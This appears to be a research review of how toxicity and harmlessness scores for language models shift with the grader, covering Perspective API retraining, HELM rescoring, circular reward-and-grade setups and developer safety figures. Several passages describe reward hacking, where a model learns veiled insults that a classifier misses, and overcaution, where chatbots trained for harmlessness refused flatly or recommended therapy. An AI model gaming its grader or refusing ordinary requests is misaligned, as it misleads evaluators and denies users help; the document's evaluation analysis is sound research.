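HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in November 2022 and extended as new models appeared. In its toxicity test, each model wrote five continuations for each of the same 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The main metric was toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5. HELM kept the scores each model received when it was added, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

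In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. On toxic prompts, they counted 13 models whose toxic fraction had changed (their full table shows 15) and 24 changes in rank. Recently added models kept the same scores. The table shows some of the changes. Rank 1 is the least toxic model.

| Model | Toxic fraction before | Toxic fraction after | Rank before | Rank after |
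|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 30 | 32 |
| Anthropic's model | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |
| Cohere xlarge (June 2022) | 0.019 | 0.018 | 8 | 6 |

Text-curie-001 rose 12 places because the middle of the ranking was crowded. Before the rescoring, 19 of the 37 models had toxic fractions between 0.085 and 0.107, so neighbouring models were only about 0.001 apart on average. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B dropped two places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 0.096, because text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 moved ahead of it.

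The order of these 19 models was uncertain even before the rescoring. About 22% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts were toxic by the 2020 labels, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 220 toxic prompts, or 1,100 continuations per model. A toxic fraction of 10% would then have a standard error of at least 0.9 percentage points. The models spanned only 2.2 points, so chance could account for many of the differences between them. A reader who treated them as roughly tied would have had little to revise when Perspective changed.

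The top of the ranking held up better. The nine least toxic models, eight of them from the AI company Cohere, were still the nine least toxic after rescoring. Their toxic fractions changed by at most 0.001. The tenth model's fraction was nearly twice the ninth's (0.041 against 0.022). Retraining that changes scores this little could reorder the top nine, but it could not close the gap between the ninth and tenth.

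However, HELM's counting method may have exaggerated the gap. If a model wrote the same toxic continuation five times, HELM counted it once but still divided by five, so the model's toxic fraction could be one fifth of what a full count would give. Pozzobon and colleagues, who worked at Cohere and its research lab, point out that HELM's settings could make some models repeat themselves, but they do not identify which ones. Rescoring the same outputs under the same counting rule cannot show whether this happened to the leading models.

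### New scores compared with inherited ones

Studies of detoxification often compare a new method with several older ones. Rerunning the older methods takes time, so researchers sometimes copy their scores from an earlier paper. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator has not changed since.

Suppose an older method's outputs had an expected maximum toxicity of 40% when Perspective scored them in 2021, but would score 30% on today's version. A new method with equally toxic outputs would also score 30%. If its developers compared that with the published 40%, they would report a one-quarter reduction in toxicity even though there was none. This error tends to favour new methods because later versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores. If retraining raised scores, the error would put new methods at a disadvantage.

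Pozzobon and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the results for UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model's word probabilities as it writes to reduce toxicity and social bias. UDDIA's developers scored their own outputs but took the results for other methods from a 2021 paper on DExperts, a method that steers a model using two others, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the UDDIA outputs, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A conference had accepted the UDDIA paper only a couple of months earlier, and the researchers who rescored the outputs found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain so large a drop.

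UDDIA nevertheless looked worse relative to the other methods than before, because their scores had fallen too. Pozzobon and colleagues placed six systems, including plain GPT-2, on a scale from 0 (least toxic) to 1 (most toxic), once with the published scores and once with the new ones. The table shows how far UDDIA and DAPT moved on this scale. DAPT detoxifies a model by continuing its training on selected text.

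| Metric | UDDIA | DAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| Toxic fraction | +0.01 | −0.22 |
| Probability of toxicity | −0.03 | −0.28 |

DAPT looked better on all three metrics. UDDIA looked clearly worse on expected maximum toxicity but hardly moved on the other two, so the evidence that its original comparison was unfair comes from only one metric. The other four systems moved little, partly because the scale always puts the least toxic system at 0 and the most toxic at 1.

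The two shifts probably have different causes. UDDIA's scores were newer than those of the methods it was compared with, which would have given it an advantage until Pozzobon and colleagues scored everything with the same version. DAPT's published scores came from the same earlier paper as those of the other older methods, so a difference in scoring dates is less likely to explain its shift. Retraining probably changed Perspective's error rate more on DAPT's outputs than on those of the other methods. If so, even scoring all methods on the same day would not guarantee a fair comparison.

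Pozzobon and colleagues warn that such shifts could change how methods rank, although the changes they describe here are in the gaps between methods. They advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, to rescore any published outputs they use for comparison, and to treat scores for unpublished outputs as out of date. For benchmarks such as HELM, they propose a control set of texts to rescore whenever maintainers add a new model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model.

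Rescoring is possible only when the outputs are available. Pozzobon and colleagues could check UDDIA because its developers cooperated, but no one can rescore a paper that reports only averages. The problem is smaller for studies that scored outputs from before and after treatment at the same time, since both scores should come from the same version of the API. A later version may still give a different percentage reduction, but the original reduction cannot be an artefact of the API being retrained between the two measurements.

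### New scores sorted by old labels

Retraining Perspective causes a less obvious error when researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many took the prompt labels from the 2020 dataset and used the current version of Perspective to score only their models' continuations. The prompts and continuations were therefore judged toxic by different standards.

Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective API to rescore text from five models in the original RealToxicityPrompts study, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. When they rescored only the continuations, measured toxicity fell for both toxic and non-toxic prompts. When they also rescored the prompts and regrouped them by their new scores, measured toxicity rose, especially in the toxic group.

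The rise comes from regrouping the prompts. In an invented example with 100 prompts, the old version labels 20 toxic. Ten of these are severe and lead to toxic output 50% of the time, while the other ten are milder and lead to it 20% of the time. The 80 non-toxic prompts lead to it 10% of the time. The later version moves the ten milder prompts into the non-toxic group.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
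|---|---|---|
| Rate of toxic output with old labels | 35% | 10% |
| Rate of toxic output with new labels | 50% | 11% |

Moving the ten prompts raises both rates, even though no output has changed, because they were the mildest prompts in their old group and are the most severe in their new one. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

On HELM, rescoring the continuations with the later version lowered text-curie-001's toxic fraction on toxic prompts from 0.107 to 0.090, but relabelling the prompts as well raised it to 0.128. Combining old labels with new scores therefore gave a figure 30% lower than using the later version for both. All 37 models had a higher toxic fraction on toxic prompts after the prompts were relabelled. A developer who used the old labels could have concluded that a model responded more safely to toxic prompts than it did by Perspective's current standard.

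### The case for retraining

Despite these problems, Jigsaw had good reasons to update the classifier. An unchanged version would have kept rating a football club as highly toxic and missing obvious swear words. Early versions also rated harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure itself and ran a public competition to find better methods. Slurs and coded insults change over time, so an unchanged classifier would gradually miss more of them.

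False alarms make the measured percentage reduction smaller than the true one. Retraining could also reduce false alarms, which would lower every score while making the measured percentage reduction more accurate. When a new score differs from a published one, the new score may well be the better estimate. Only human ratings of the same texts could show which version was more accurate.

Jigsaw made things difficult for researchers by replacing one version with another without identifying either. If it had kept old versions available, researchers could have used the latest one for new work and an older one to check published results. Other projects already keep records of their versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite the evaluation harness, widely used software for testing language models that is maintained by the research group EleutherAI. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever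 they make a change that prevents new results from being compared with old ones, and they record the date and a description of the change.

### The closure and the search for a successor

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, so after 31 December 2026 nobody will be able to use it to check a published score or to score a new model's output for comparison with an old one's. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to progress in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and says it will not help directly with migration.

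To try to preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026. They published scores for 5.9 million texts, including RealToxicityPrompts and the outputs of several detoxification studies. Each record includes the time of the query, which is the closest substitute for a version number. Developers of new classifiers can compare their own scores with this fixed set. Researchers cannot use the archive to recover the versions used in 2020 or 2023, and it contains no scores for models that appear after the closure.

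They also set out ten requirements for a successor, which they derived from Perspective's shortcomings.

| Requirement | What the successor or its maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a version that papers can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
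| Uncertainty | Return scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Test and report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from companies and from the models it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and annotation instructions to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and preserve disagreement |
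| Accountability | Publish independent audits and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Spread funding across several institutions |

Hartmann and colleagues have proposed this system but have not built it or estimated its cost, and they acknowledge that funding is a serious obstacle. Some requirements also conflict with privacy, because judging a message in context means collecting information about the people involved.

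None of the classifiers they assessed meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. Discourse, which makes forum software, found that Detoxify worked well on sites with zero tolerance for toxicity but flagged too many posts in more lenient communities.

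OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service with 13 fixed categories of harm, could also be retrained without notice. According to Hartmann and colleagues, users call it through a name that always refers to the latest model, which OpenAI may change. Researchers who switched to it would adopt a new definition of harm and still lack a stable scale.

Researchers have more control over guard models with open weights, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, because they can download a particular version, keep using it, and write the definition of harm into the prompt. But changing the prompt can alter the scores just as retraining can, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that researchers rarely keep careful track of prompt versions. In October 2025, OpenAI and ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety tools, released another open model, gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's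 *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes it as a core component of OpenAI's own safety systems.

Jigsaw could still make old results easier to check by releasing Perspective's models. Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to publish the versions for each language, along with the annotation guidelines and remaining score data. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of such a release or of a replacement for Perspective, including among the projects on Jigsaw's website. For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights and a stated version. They would use the archived Perspective scores only for historical comparison.

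## Detoxification graded by classifiers other than the one used in training

Many detoxification methods use the same classifier, or closely related ones, for training and evaluation. A low toxicity score may then mean that the model writes less toxic text, or only that it writes toxic text the classifier misses. A few studies have checked their results with a second classifier, an LLM judge or human raters. Toxicity usually fell under the second measure too, and methods that did much better than others on the first measure still did better on the second. The size of the reduction and the amount of remaining toxicity varied widely, and some of the second classifiers were less independent of the first than they appeared.

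### Training and grading with one classifier

Evaluation becomes circular when a tool labels or scores texts, researchers use its output to train or filter a model, and they then grade the result with the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues found Perspective API used in all three steps and argue that this ended up "rewarding errors rather than catching them".

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic, and a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. It then flags 80 toxic texts and 45 harmless ones. If a method removes every flagged text, 875 texts remain, of which 20 are toxic. The true rate of toxicity has fallen from 10% to 2.3%, but the rate measured by the classifier has fallen to zero, because the remaining toxic texts are the ones it misses. A second classifier with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would flag 16 of these 20 texts and about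 43 harmless ones, so the rate it measures would fall from 12.5% to 6.7%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, its measured rate would also fall to zero. A second classifier is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

A filter can only remove text, whereas training changes what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the reward comes from a toxicity classifier, toxic text that the classifier misses earns the same reward as harmless text. In the worst case, the model replaces every open insult with a veiled one, and the measured toxicity rate falls to zero while the true rate stays at 10%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

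According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A model trained to get low Perspective scores would have faced no penalty for toxic text after that point.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used the same open classifier to train a model and to measure its toxicity. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The share of replies the classifier rated toxic fell from 23% to 11%.

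They also trained versions of the model on pairs chosen by probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. The text classifier measured these versions' toxicity at 14% and 15%, so toxicity fell even when a different classifier had chosen the training pairs. But the probes were trained on the text classifier's labels, so the two were not independent. Each result comes from a single training run and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

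### Perspective as reward and grader

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) detoxified GPT-2 with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus a text's Perspective toxicity score, so a text that scored 0.2 received a reward of 0.8. They also used Perspective to measure how toxic the trained model was.

They wanted to compare two ways of giving the reward. In one version, the model received a single reward for the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence minus its score after it. If a sentence raised the score from 0.1 to 0.4, its reward was −0.3. The sum of these rewards over a text depends only on the final score, so both versions train the model toward the same goal. The sentence rewards also show the model where the toxicity arose.

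The table shows the highest toxicity score among four continuations, averaged over prompts, and the perplexity. Lower perplexity means more natural text. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer a model while it generates text.

| Method | Toxicity (Perspective) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
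| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The comparison with GeDi and DExperts favours the two new versions, because only they trained on scores from Perspective, which also graded the results. This advantage could explain the whole-text version's lead of just 0.006 over DExperts. The comparison between the two reward schemes is fairer, since both trained on Perspective. But a scheme that optimises the score more effectively may also exploit more of the classifier's errors.

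The low perplexity rules out the crudest exploitation, in which the model writes gibberish that happens to score well. A penalty for straying too far from the original GPT-2 also helped prevent this. Neither safeguard would detect fluent but veiled insults. Wu and colleagues had people evaluate their method on a second task, question answering, but relied on automatic scores for detoxification. Their study shows that sentence rewards lower Perspective scores faster, but not how much of the reduction a reader would notice.

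### DExperts and its human comparisons

In DExperts the link between training and grading is looser. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained two helper models on comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the "expert" from about 1.4 million that no annotator had. At each step, all three models score every possible next word, and the system combines the scores:

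z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the original model's score for a word, z⁺ is the expert's, and z⁻ is the anti-expert's. A word becomes less likely in the output when the anti-expert assigns it a much higher probability than the expert does. Setting α to 2 gave a reasonable balance between low toxicity and natural text.

This training did not directly use Perspective, the grader, although Jigsaw supplied both Perspective and the training comments. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut the probability of toxicity from 52.0% to 12.8%. GeDi cut it to 21.7%, and DAPT only to 36.0%, even though Liu and colleagues had used Perspective to select DAPT's training text. Using the grader in training therefore does not guarantee a better score than other methods.

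Liu and colleagues considered automatic classifiers too inaccurate to rely on alone, so they also ran a human evaluation. Three crowd workers judged each of 960 pairs of continuations of the same prompt. Each pair compared DExperts with plain GPT-2 or one of three older methods, with 240 pairs for each alternative. Raters picked DExperts as less toxic more often than each alternative, so it still improved on GPT-2 and still ranked first.

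DExperts' lead over GPT-2 looks small. Raters judged it less toxic "10% more often than the other way around", which most likely means ten percentage points. With 240 comparisons, the standard error is up to 6.5 points, so the true lead could be close to zero or around twenty points.

This figure is not directly comparable with Perspective's fall from 52.0% to 12.8%, so it does not show that the classifier exaggerated. As in the DeepMind study's dialect test, Perspective's figures cover 25 continuations per prompt, while the raters judged single ones. On the same assumption of equal risk for every prompt, 52.0% and 12.8% correspond to about 2.9% and 0.5% of single continuations. Most comparisons would then have involved two texts that scored below Perspective's cutoff, and a large human margin would have been surprising. The raters could also prefer one of two such texts over the other. The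 human evaluation supports the claim that DExperts reduces toxicity, but it was not designed to check the size of the reduction.

### A second classifier with open weights

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, added a second classifier because Perspective's scores could change over time. They studied a method in which a small reward model rates the possible next words and the system adds β times this rating to each word's score, so a higher β means stronger detoxification. The original version, RAD-V, processes each candidate word separately, while their faster version, RAD-Q, rates all candidates at once. They trained one RAD-Q model to imitate RAD-V and another directly on labelled comments from Jigsaw.

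They graded the outputs with Perspective and an open classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, and reported the same relative results with both. The table shows the probability of toxicity on 10,000 prompts when the system chose each word from the 20 most likely.

| Version | Classifier | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | Perspective | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| RAD-V | RoBERTa | 22.3% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
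| RAD-Q, imitating RAD-V | Perspective | 13.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| RAD-Q, imitating RAD-V | RoBERTa | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| RAD-Q, trained on labels | Perspective | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| RAD-Q, trained on labels | RoBERTa | 23.8% | 6.3% | 2.9% |

Toxicity falls steadily as β rises on both classifiers, and by similar percentages. Between the weakest and strongest settings, toxicity from RAD-V fell by 99% as measured by Perspective and by 95% as measured by RoBERTa. For the version trained on labels, the reductions were 98% and 88%.

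The toxicity levels from the two classifiers are much further apart. At β = 100, RoBERTa rated RAD-V's output toxic for about ten times as many prompts as Perspective did. But the expected maximum toxicity at that setting was lower according to RoBERTa (0.072) than according to Perspective (0.149). Perspective evidently gave many texts a low to middling score, while RoBERTa scored most texts near zero and a few very high. RAD-V therefore looks more toxic under Perspective if a paper reports average scores, but more toxic under RoBERTa if it reports the share above a cutoff.

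The three versions ranked in the same order under both classifiers at β = 10 but not at the stronger settings. At β = 300, Perspective flagged output for so few prompts that its scores hardly separated the versions. Under RoBERTa, the version trained on labels scored clearly worse, at 2.9% against 1.1% for the others. That version also wrote the least natural text, with a perplexity of 46 compared with 19 for RAD-V, so some of the additional flags may be false alarms. A second classifier can thus reveal differences when the first flags almost nothing, but someone has to read the flagged texts to check whether those differences are real.

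### The same models under four classifiers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of this kind in *Dr. Post-Training*, grading every final model with four classifiers. They started from a standard recipe for detoxification with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a hate speech detector called LFTW supplied the reward.

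Hu and colleagues tested methods that ignore some of the model's continuations during training. Each continuation would change the model's parameters in a particular direction, g. The methods compare this with a target direction, g*, by calculating the inner product of the two:

s = ⟨g, g*⟩

If s is negative, the continuation would push the model away from the target, and the method drops it. An older method called IIF does this once per round of training. The Global Subset method does it at every training step, and the Layer-Wise Subset method selects continuations separately for each layer of the network.

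The target direction can be either the one that most increases the expected reward or the one that PPO's ordinary training objective would follow. With the expected-reward target, the curated methods optimise the reward from LFTW more directly than standard PPO does. A low toxicity score from LFTW therefore shows only that the optimisation worked, and evidence of lower toxicity has to come from the other three classifiers.

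The main grader, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, is an odd choice because the continuations were in English and it appears to have been built for Danish. "Da" is the language code for Danish, and the classifier's publisher, DaNLP, produces tools for Danish text. Hu and colleagues adopted it from earlier work and from an example published with TRL, a software library for training language models. They report no check of its accuracy on English. The other two graders, from the developers s-nlp and Unitary, are English toxicity classifiers.

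The table shows the average toxicity probability on 500 test prompts according to the main grader and the reward model. The curated methods used the expected-reward target, calculated from a separate set of prompts.

| Method | Main grader (DaNLP) | Reward model (LFTW) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 6.98% | 0.20% |
| IIF | 1.71% | 0.01% |
| Global Subset | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| Layer-Wise Subset | 0.68% | 0.02% |

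All four classifiers scored all three curated methods far below standard PPO. When the methods used PPO's ordinary objective as the target, all four scored them close to standard PPO. In one such configuration, the two Subset methods scored 5.3% and 5.2% on the main grader, compared with 7.0% for standard PPO. This pattern would be hard to explain as a quirk of one classifier.

The size of the advantage was less stable. IIF's average toxicity was about a quarter of standard PPO's on the main grader, but about a tenth on the two English classifiers. The ranking of the curated methods also changed. IIF did clearly worse than the Layer-Wise method on the main grader, but the English classifiers showed no difference beyond noise. Hu and colleagues also repeated the training with a faster, approximate calculation of s. The broad result was the same, but Global Subset's score on the main grader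 rose from 0.84% to 1.55%, which cut its advantage over standard PPO from about eightfold to less than fivefold.

Ratios like these can change a lot with small changes in the scores, because the scores are so close to zero. Unitary's classifier gave standard PPO an average of 0.85% and the curated methods about 0.06% to 0.07%, with almost no variation between training runs. The lower scores may be roughly what the classifier gives any ordinary sentence. If so, the ratio depends as much on the classifier's minimum score as on the methods.

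Agreement among the four classifiers is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones would be. LFTW was the training target, and DaNLP was probably applied to the wrong language. The two English classifiers both learned from Jigsaw's toxic comments, so they may both miss the kinds of toxicity that Jigsaw's annotators missed. If each misses 20% of toxic texts, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but both could miss the full 20% if their errors overlap.

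The test therefore amounts to roughly one good check, in which the gain from optimising for LFTW also appeared under classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels. This is still better than using the same classifier for both reward and grading. Human raters would have addressed the classifiers' shared blind spots. They could also have shown whether the continuations were still worth reading, since a model that writes only bland filler would score well on any toxicity classifier.

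### Rewriting toxic sentences

Detoxification can also mean rewriting someone else's toxic sentence. A good rewrite must remove the harm and also keep the rest of the meaning. These goals conflict, and evaluators can rank different systems first because they weigh the goals differently, even when nobody has trained a system on the grader.

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared two prompts for rewriting harmful text. The guided prompt listed the harmful words and asked the model to change only those. The unguided prompt allowed the model to rephrase the whole sentence. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrote 60 English texts both ways. Half came from HateXplain and half were written for the study. Park labeled 30 of the texts "strong" and 30 "mild", but the labels were not independently validated.

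Thirty-one people each judged all 60 pairs, giving 1,860 judgements. They did not know which version was which, and chose the rewrite that was more appropriate as a detoxified version of the original. A version won a text if it received more votes than the other version and more than "no clear difference". OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

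The automatic evaluation covered only the 30 texts from HateXplain. It combined the fall in the Perspective score, ΔT, with BERTScore, S, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning:

Q = λ·ΔT + (1 − λ)·S

The weight λ sets how much toxicity counts relative to similarity.

| Evaluator | Guided wins | Unguided wins | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (60 texts) | 15 | 39 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (60 texts) | 5 | 42 | 13 |
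| Similarity only, λ = 0 (30 texts) | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Mostly similarity, λ = 0.2 (30 texts) | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Mostly toxicity, λ = 0.6 (30 texts) | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| Toxicity only, λ = 1 (30 texts) | 7 | 23 | 0 |

The weight λ determines which version wins under the automatic score. Guided rewrites were more similar to the originals (0.911 against 0.862), while unguided rewrites reduced the Perspective score more (by 0.527 against 0.424). On these averages, the two versions tie at λ = 0.32, so a higher weight tends to favour unguided rewriting and a lower one guided rewriting. Park used 0.6 for the main comparison of five models on 300 texts, and unguided rewriting won with all five.

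People also preferred unguided rewriting overall. The unguided version won 26 to 1 on the mild texts, but the guided version was slightly ahead on the strong texts, at 14 to 13. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each favoured the unguided version about as much on strong texts as on mild ones. The automatic scores on the 300 texts showed no comparable split either, although that could be partly because the texts were different.

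The LLM judges thus got the overall winner right but did poorly on individual texts. Where both people and the judge had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with people on 29 of 43 texts, or 67%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.07. For GPT-4o-mini it was −0.12, slightly worse than chance. A judge that always picked the unguided version would have matched people on 39 of the 54 texts with a clear human winner, or 72%. Researchers could have relied on either judge here to learn which method is better on average, but not to choose the better rewrite of a particular sentence.

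The raters' reasons explain why their preferences varied. Those who chose a guided rewrite mostly said that the alternative changed too much (42%) or that their choice better preserved the meaning (27%). Those who chose an unguided rewrite mostly said that the alternative was still harmful (36%) or that their choice reduced toxicity more (29%). In one case, the guided version deleted a swear word but left "You're a waste of space", and lost by 25 votes to 4.

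Park's results come from one model and one wording of each prompt, and the large number of raters does not make up for having only 60 texts. The guided prompt also differed in two ways, with a list of the harmful words and an instruction to leave the rest alone, so the study does not establish that guided rewriting suits strongly toxic text in general.

One guided rewrite contains an error that neither automatic measure, Perspective or BERTScore, is designed to catch. The original text called a comment "dumb" and told its author to think before speaking. The guided rewrite changed only "dumb" to "thoughtful", which turned the criticism into praise followed by a rebuke. Both measures would probably still rate the rewrite as good, because it has no rude words and keeps nearly all of the original wording. People preferred the unguided version by 26 votes to 4.

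## Developers' harmlessness figures under different graders

Companies that release language models publish their own figures for how harmless the models are. Three early papers, from Anthropic, Meta and Peking University, used more than one measure. The improvements held up across measures, but the amount of remaining harm depended heavily on the grader and the prompts. In their 2026 system cards for new models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared each model with earlier ones, mostly on internal tests that some of the companies have since changed.

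### Anthropic's preference model and its crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot on people's choices between replies. Crowdworkers talked to a model and saw two replies at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant.

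These choices trained a preference model, which gives each reply a score s. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Bai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies with high preference scores. To check the result, they had crowdworkers compare the finished models in new conversations, and they converted the crowdworkers' choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred, and one unit of preference score equals about 174 Elo points.

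The new comparisons confirmed that training had reduced harm. Models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much less harmful than models trained only for helpfulness, and crowdworkers found the helpfulness-only models far easier to provoke.

The size of the gain was less certain. When Bai and colleagues compared versions of the chatbot from different points in training, the preference model significantly overestimated their Elo ratings from crowdworkers. For example, if it predicted a lead of two units when the true lead was one, it would predict that people prefer the newer version 88% of the time, when they actually prefer it 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues published this comparison only for helpfulness, so the size of any similar error for harmlessness is unknown.

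Much of the overestimate came from differences between the conversations being scored. During training, the preference model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' test, the models being compared wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues used the preference model to score the crowdworkers' own conversations, its estimates were much closer to the human ratings. Two graders can therefore seem to disagree because they have graded different material.

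The rest of the gap may partly reflect overoptimisation, the problem described earlier for toxicity classifiers. Bai and colleagues tested for this by training a separate preference model on each half of their data. They used one to train the chatbot and the other only to grade it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Both models were trained on judgments from the same crowdworkers, so this test probably understates the problem.

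Overoptimising for harmlessness led some early chatbots to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers had always picked the worse reply, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough for a very good score. They partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts that called for a helpful answer.

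The preference model's harmlessness data, roughly 44,000 comparisons, also came entirely from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The 22,000 comparisons collected from later models covered only helpfulness.

Human judgement was a noisy standard too. On about 320 pairs of replies, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.26. The pairs covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the dataset already excluded those for which crowdworkers had only the weakest preference. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A different group of raters could well have rated the chatbots differently, even if they had also found an improvement.

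### Near-zero toxicity and human-rated violations in Llama 2

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reported one of the largest reductions in toxicity of any chatbot. It used the ToxiGen hate speech dataset, which covers 13 minority groups. A classifier based on RoBERTa and trained for ToxiGen rated 24.60% of the continuations from the largest Llama 2 model as toxic before fine-tuning, compared with 0.01% of those from the chat version.

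Meta also had people rate the chat models' answers to adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a safety violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. The table compares the two tests.

| Chat model | Toxic on ToxiGen | Position by human-rated violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat (four sizes) | 0.00% to 0.02% | Lowest, or close to it |
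| ChatGPT | 0.20% | Next, with Falcon |
| Falcon | 7.89% | Next, with ChatGPT |
| MPT | 16.33% | After ChatGPT and Falcon |

The models rank in roughly the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them differ. The tests may also have used different versions of Falcon and MPT. Falcon is hundreds of times as toxic as Llama 2-Chat by the classifier, but Meta describes Falcon's violation rate as similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Meta found that Falcon usually wrote only one or two sentences, which left less room for unsafe content but also made its answers less helpful.

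The paper shows the violation rates in charts but gives hardly any numbers in its text. It says that Falcon's average rating is much lower than Llama 2-Chat's "although their violation percentages look similar (3.88 vs 4.45)". If these are violation percentages, people found violations in Llama 2-Chat's answers over 200 times as often as the classifier found toxicity (4.45% against 0.02%). But the figures could instead be average ratings on the five-point scale, which would better fit the claim that Falcon's average rating is much lower.

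Meta's red teaming gives clearer evidence that harm remained. Expert testers initially found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made the smallest model produce a violation. After several rounds of improvements, the rate fell 75% to 0.45, so each tester still found a successful prompt about every two hours. The same model's chat version scored 0.00% on ToxiGen.

These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. ToxiGen tests for hateful language about minorities. Meta's human raters also looked for help with crimes and for unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. One prompt asked about starting a car without a key, and Google's PaLM politely explained how to do it with a paper clip or a screwdriver. That answer contains no hate speech, so a hate speech classifier should not flag it. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations for unqualified advice, sometimes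 because it left out a disclaimer, and ToxiGen does not test for such advice.

The prompts also differed in difficulty. Meta's testers wrote theirs to provoke violations, whereas ToxiGen dates from a time when most models only continued a text. Such a model, given a series of hateful sentences, will probably write another one, while a chat model can decline or comment on them. Meta warned that most such benchmarks were designed for models without chat training. Because the prompts, the definition of harm and the grader all changed between the two tests, the results cannot show how often the ToxiGen classifier was wrong. To measure that, people would have to rate the same continuations.

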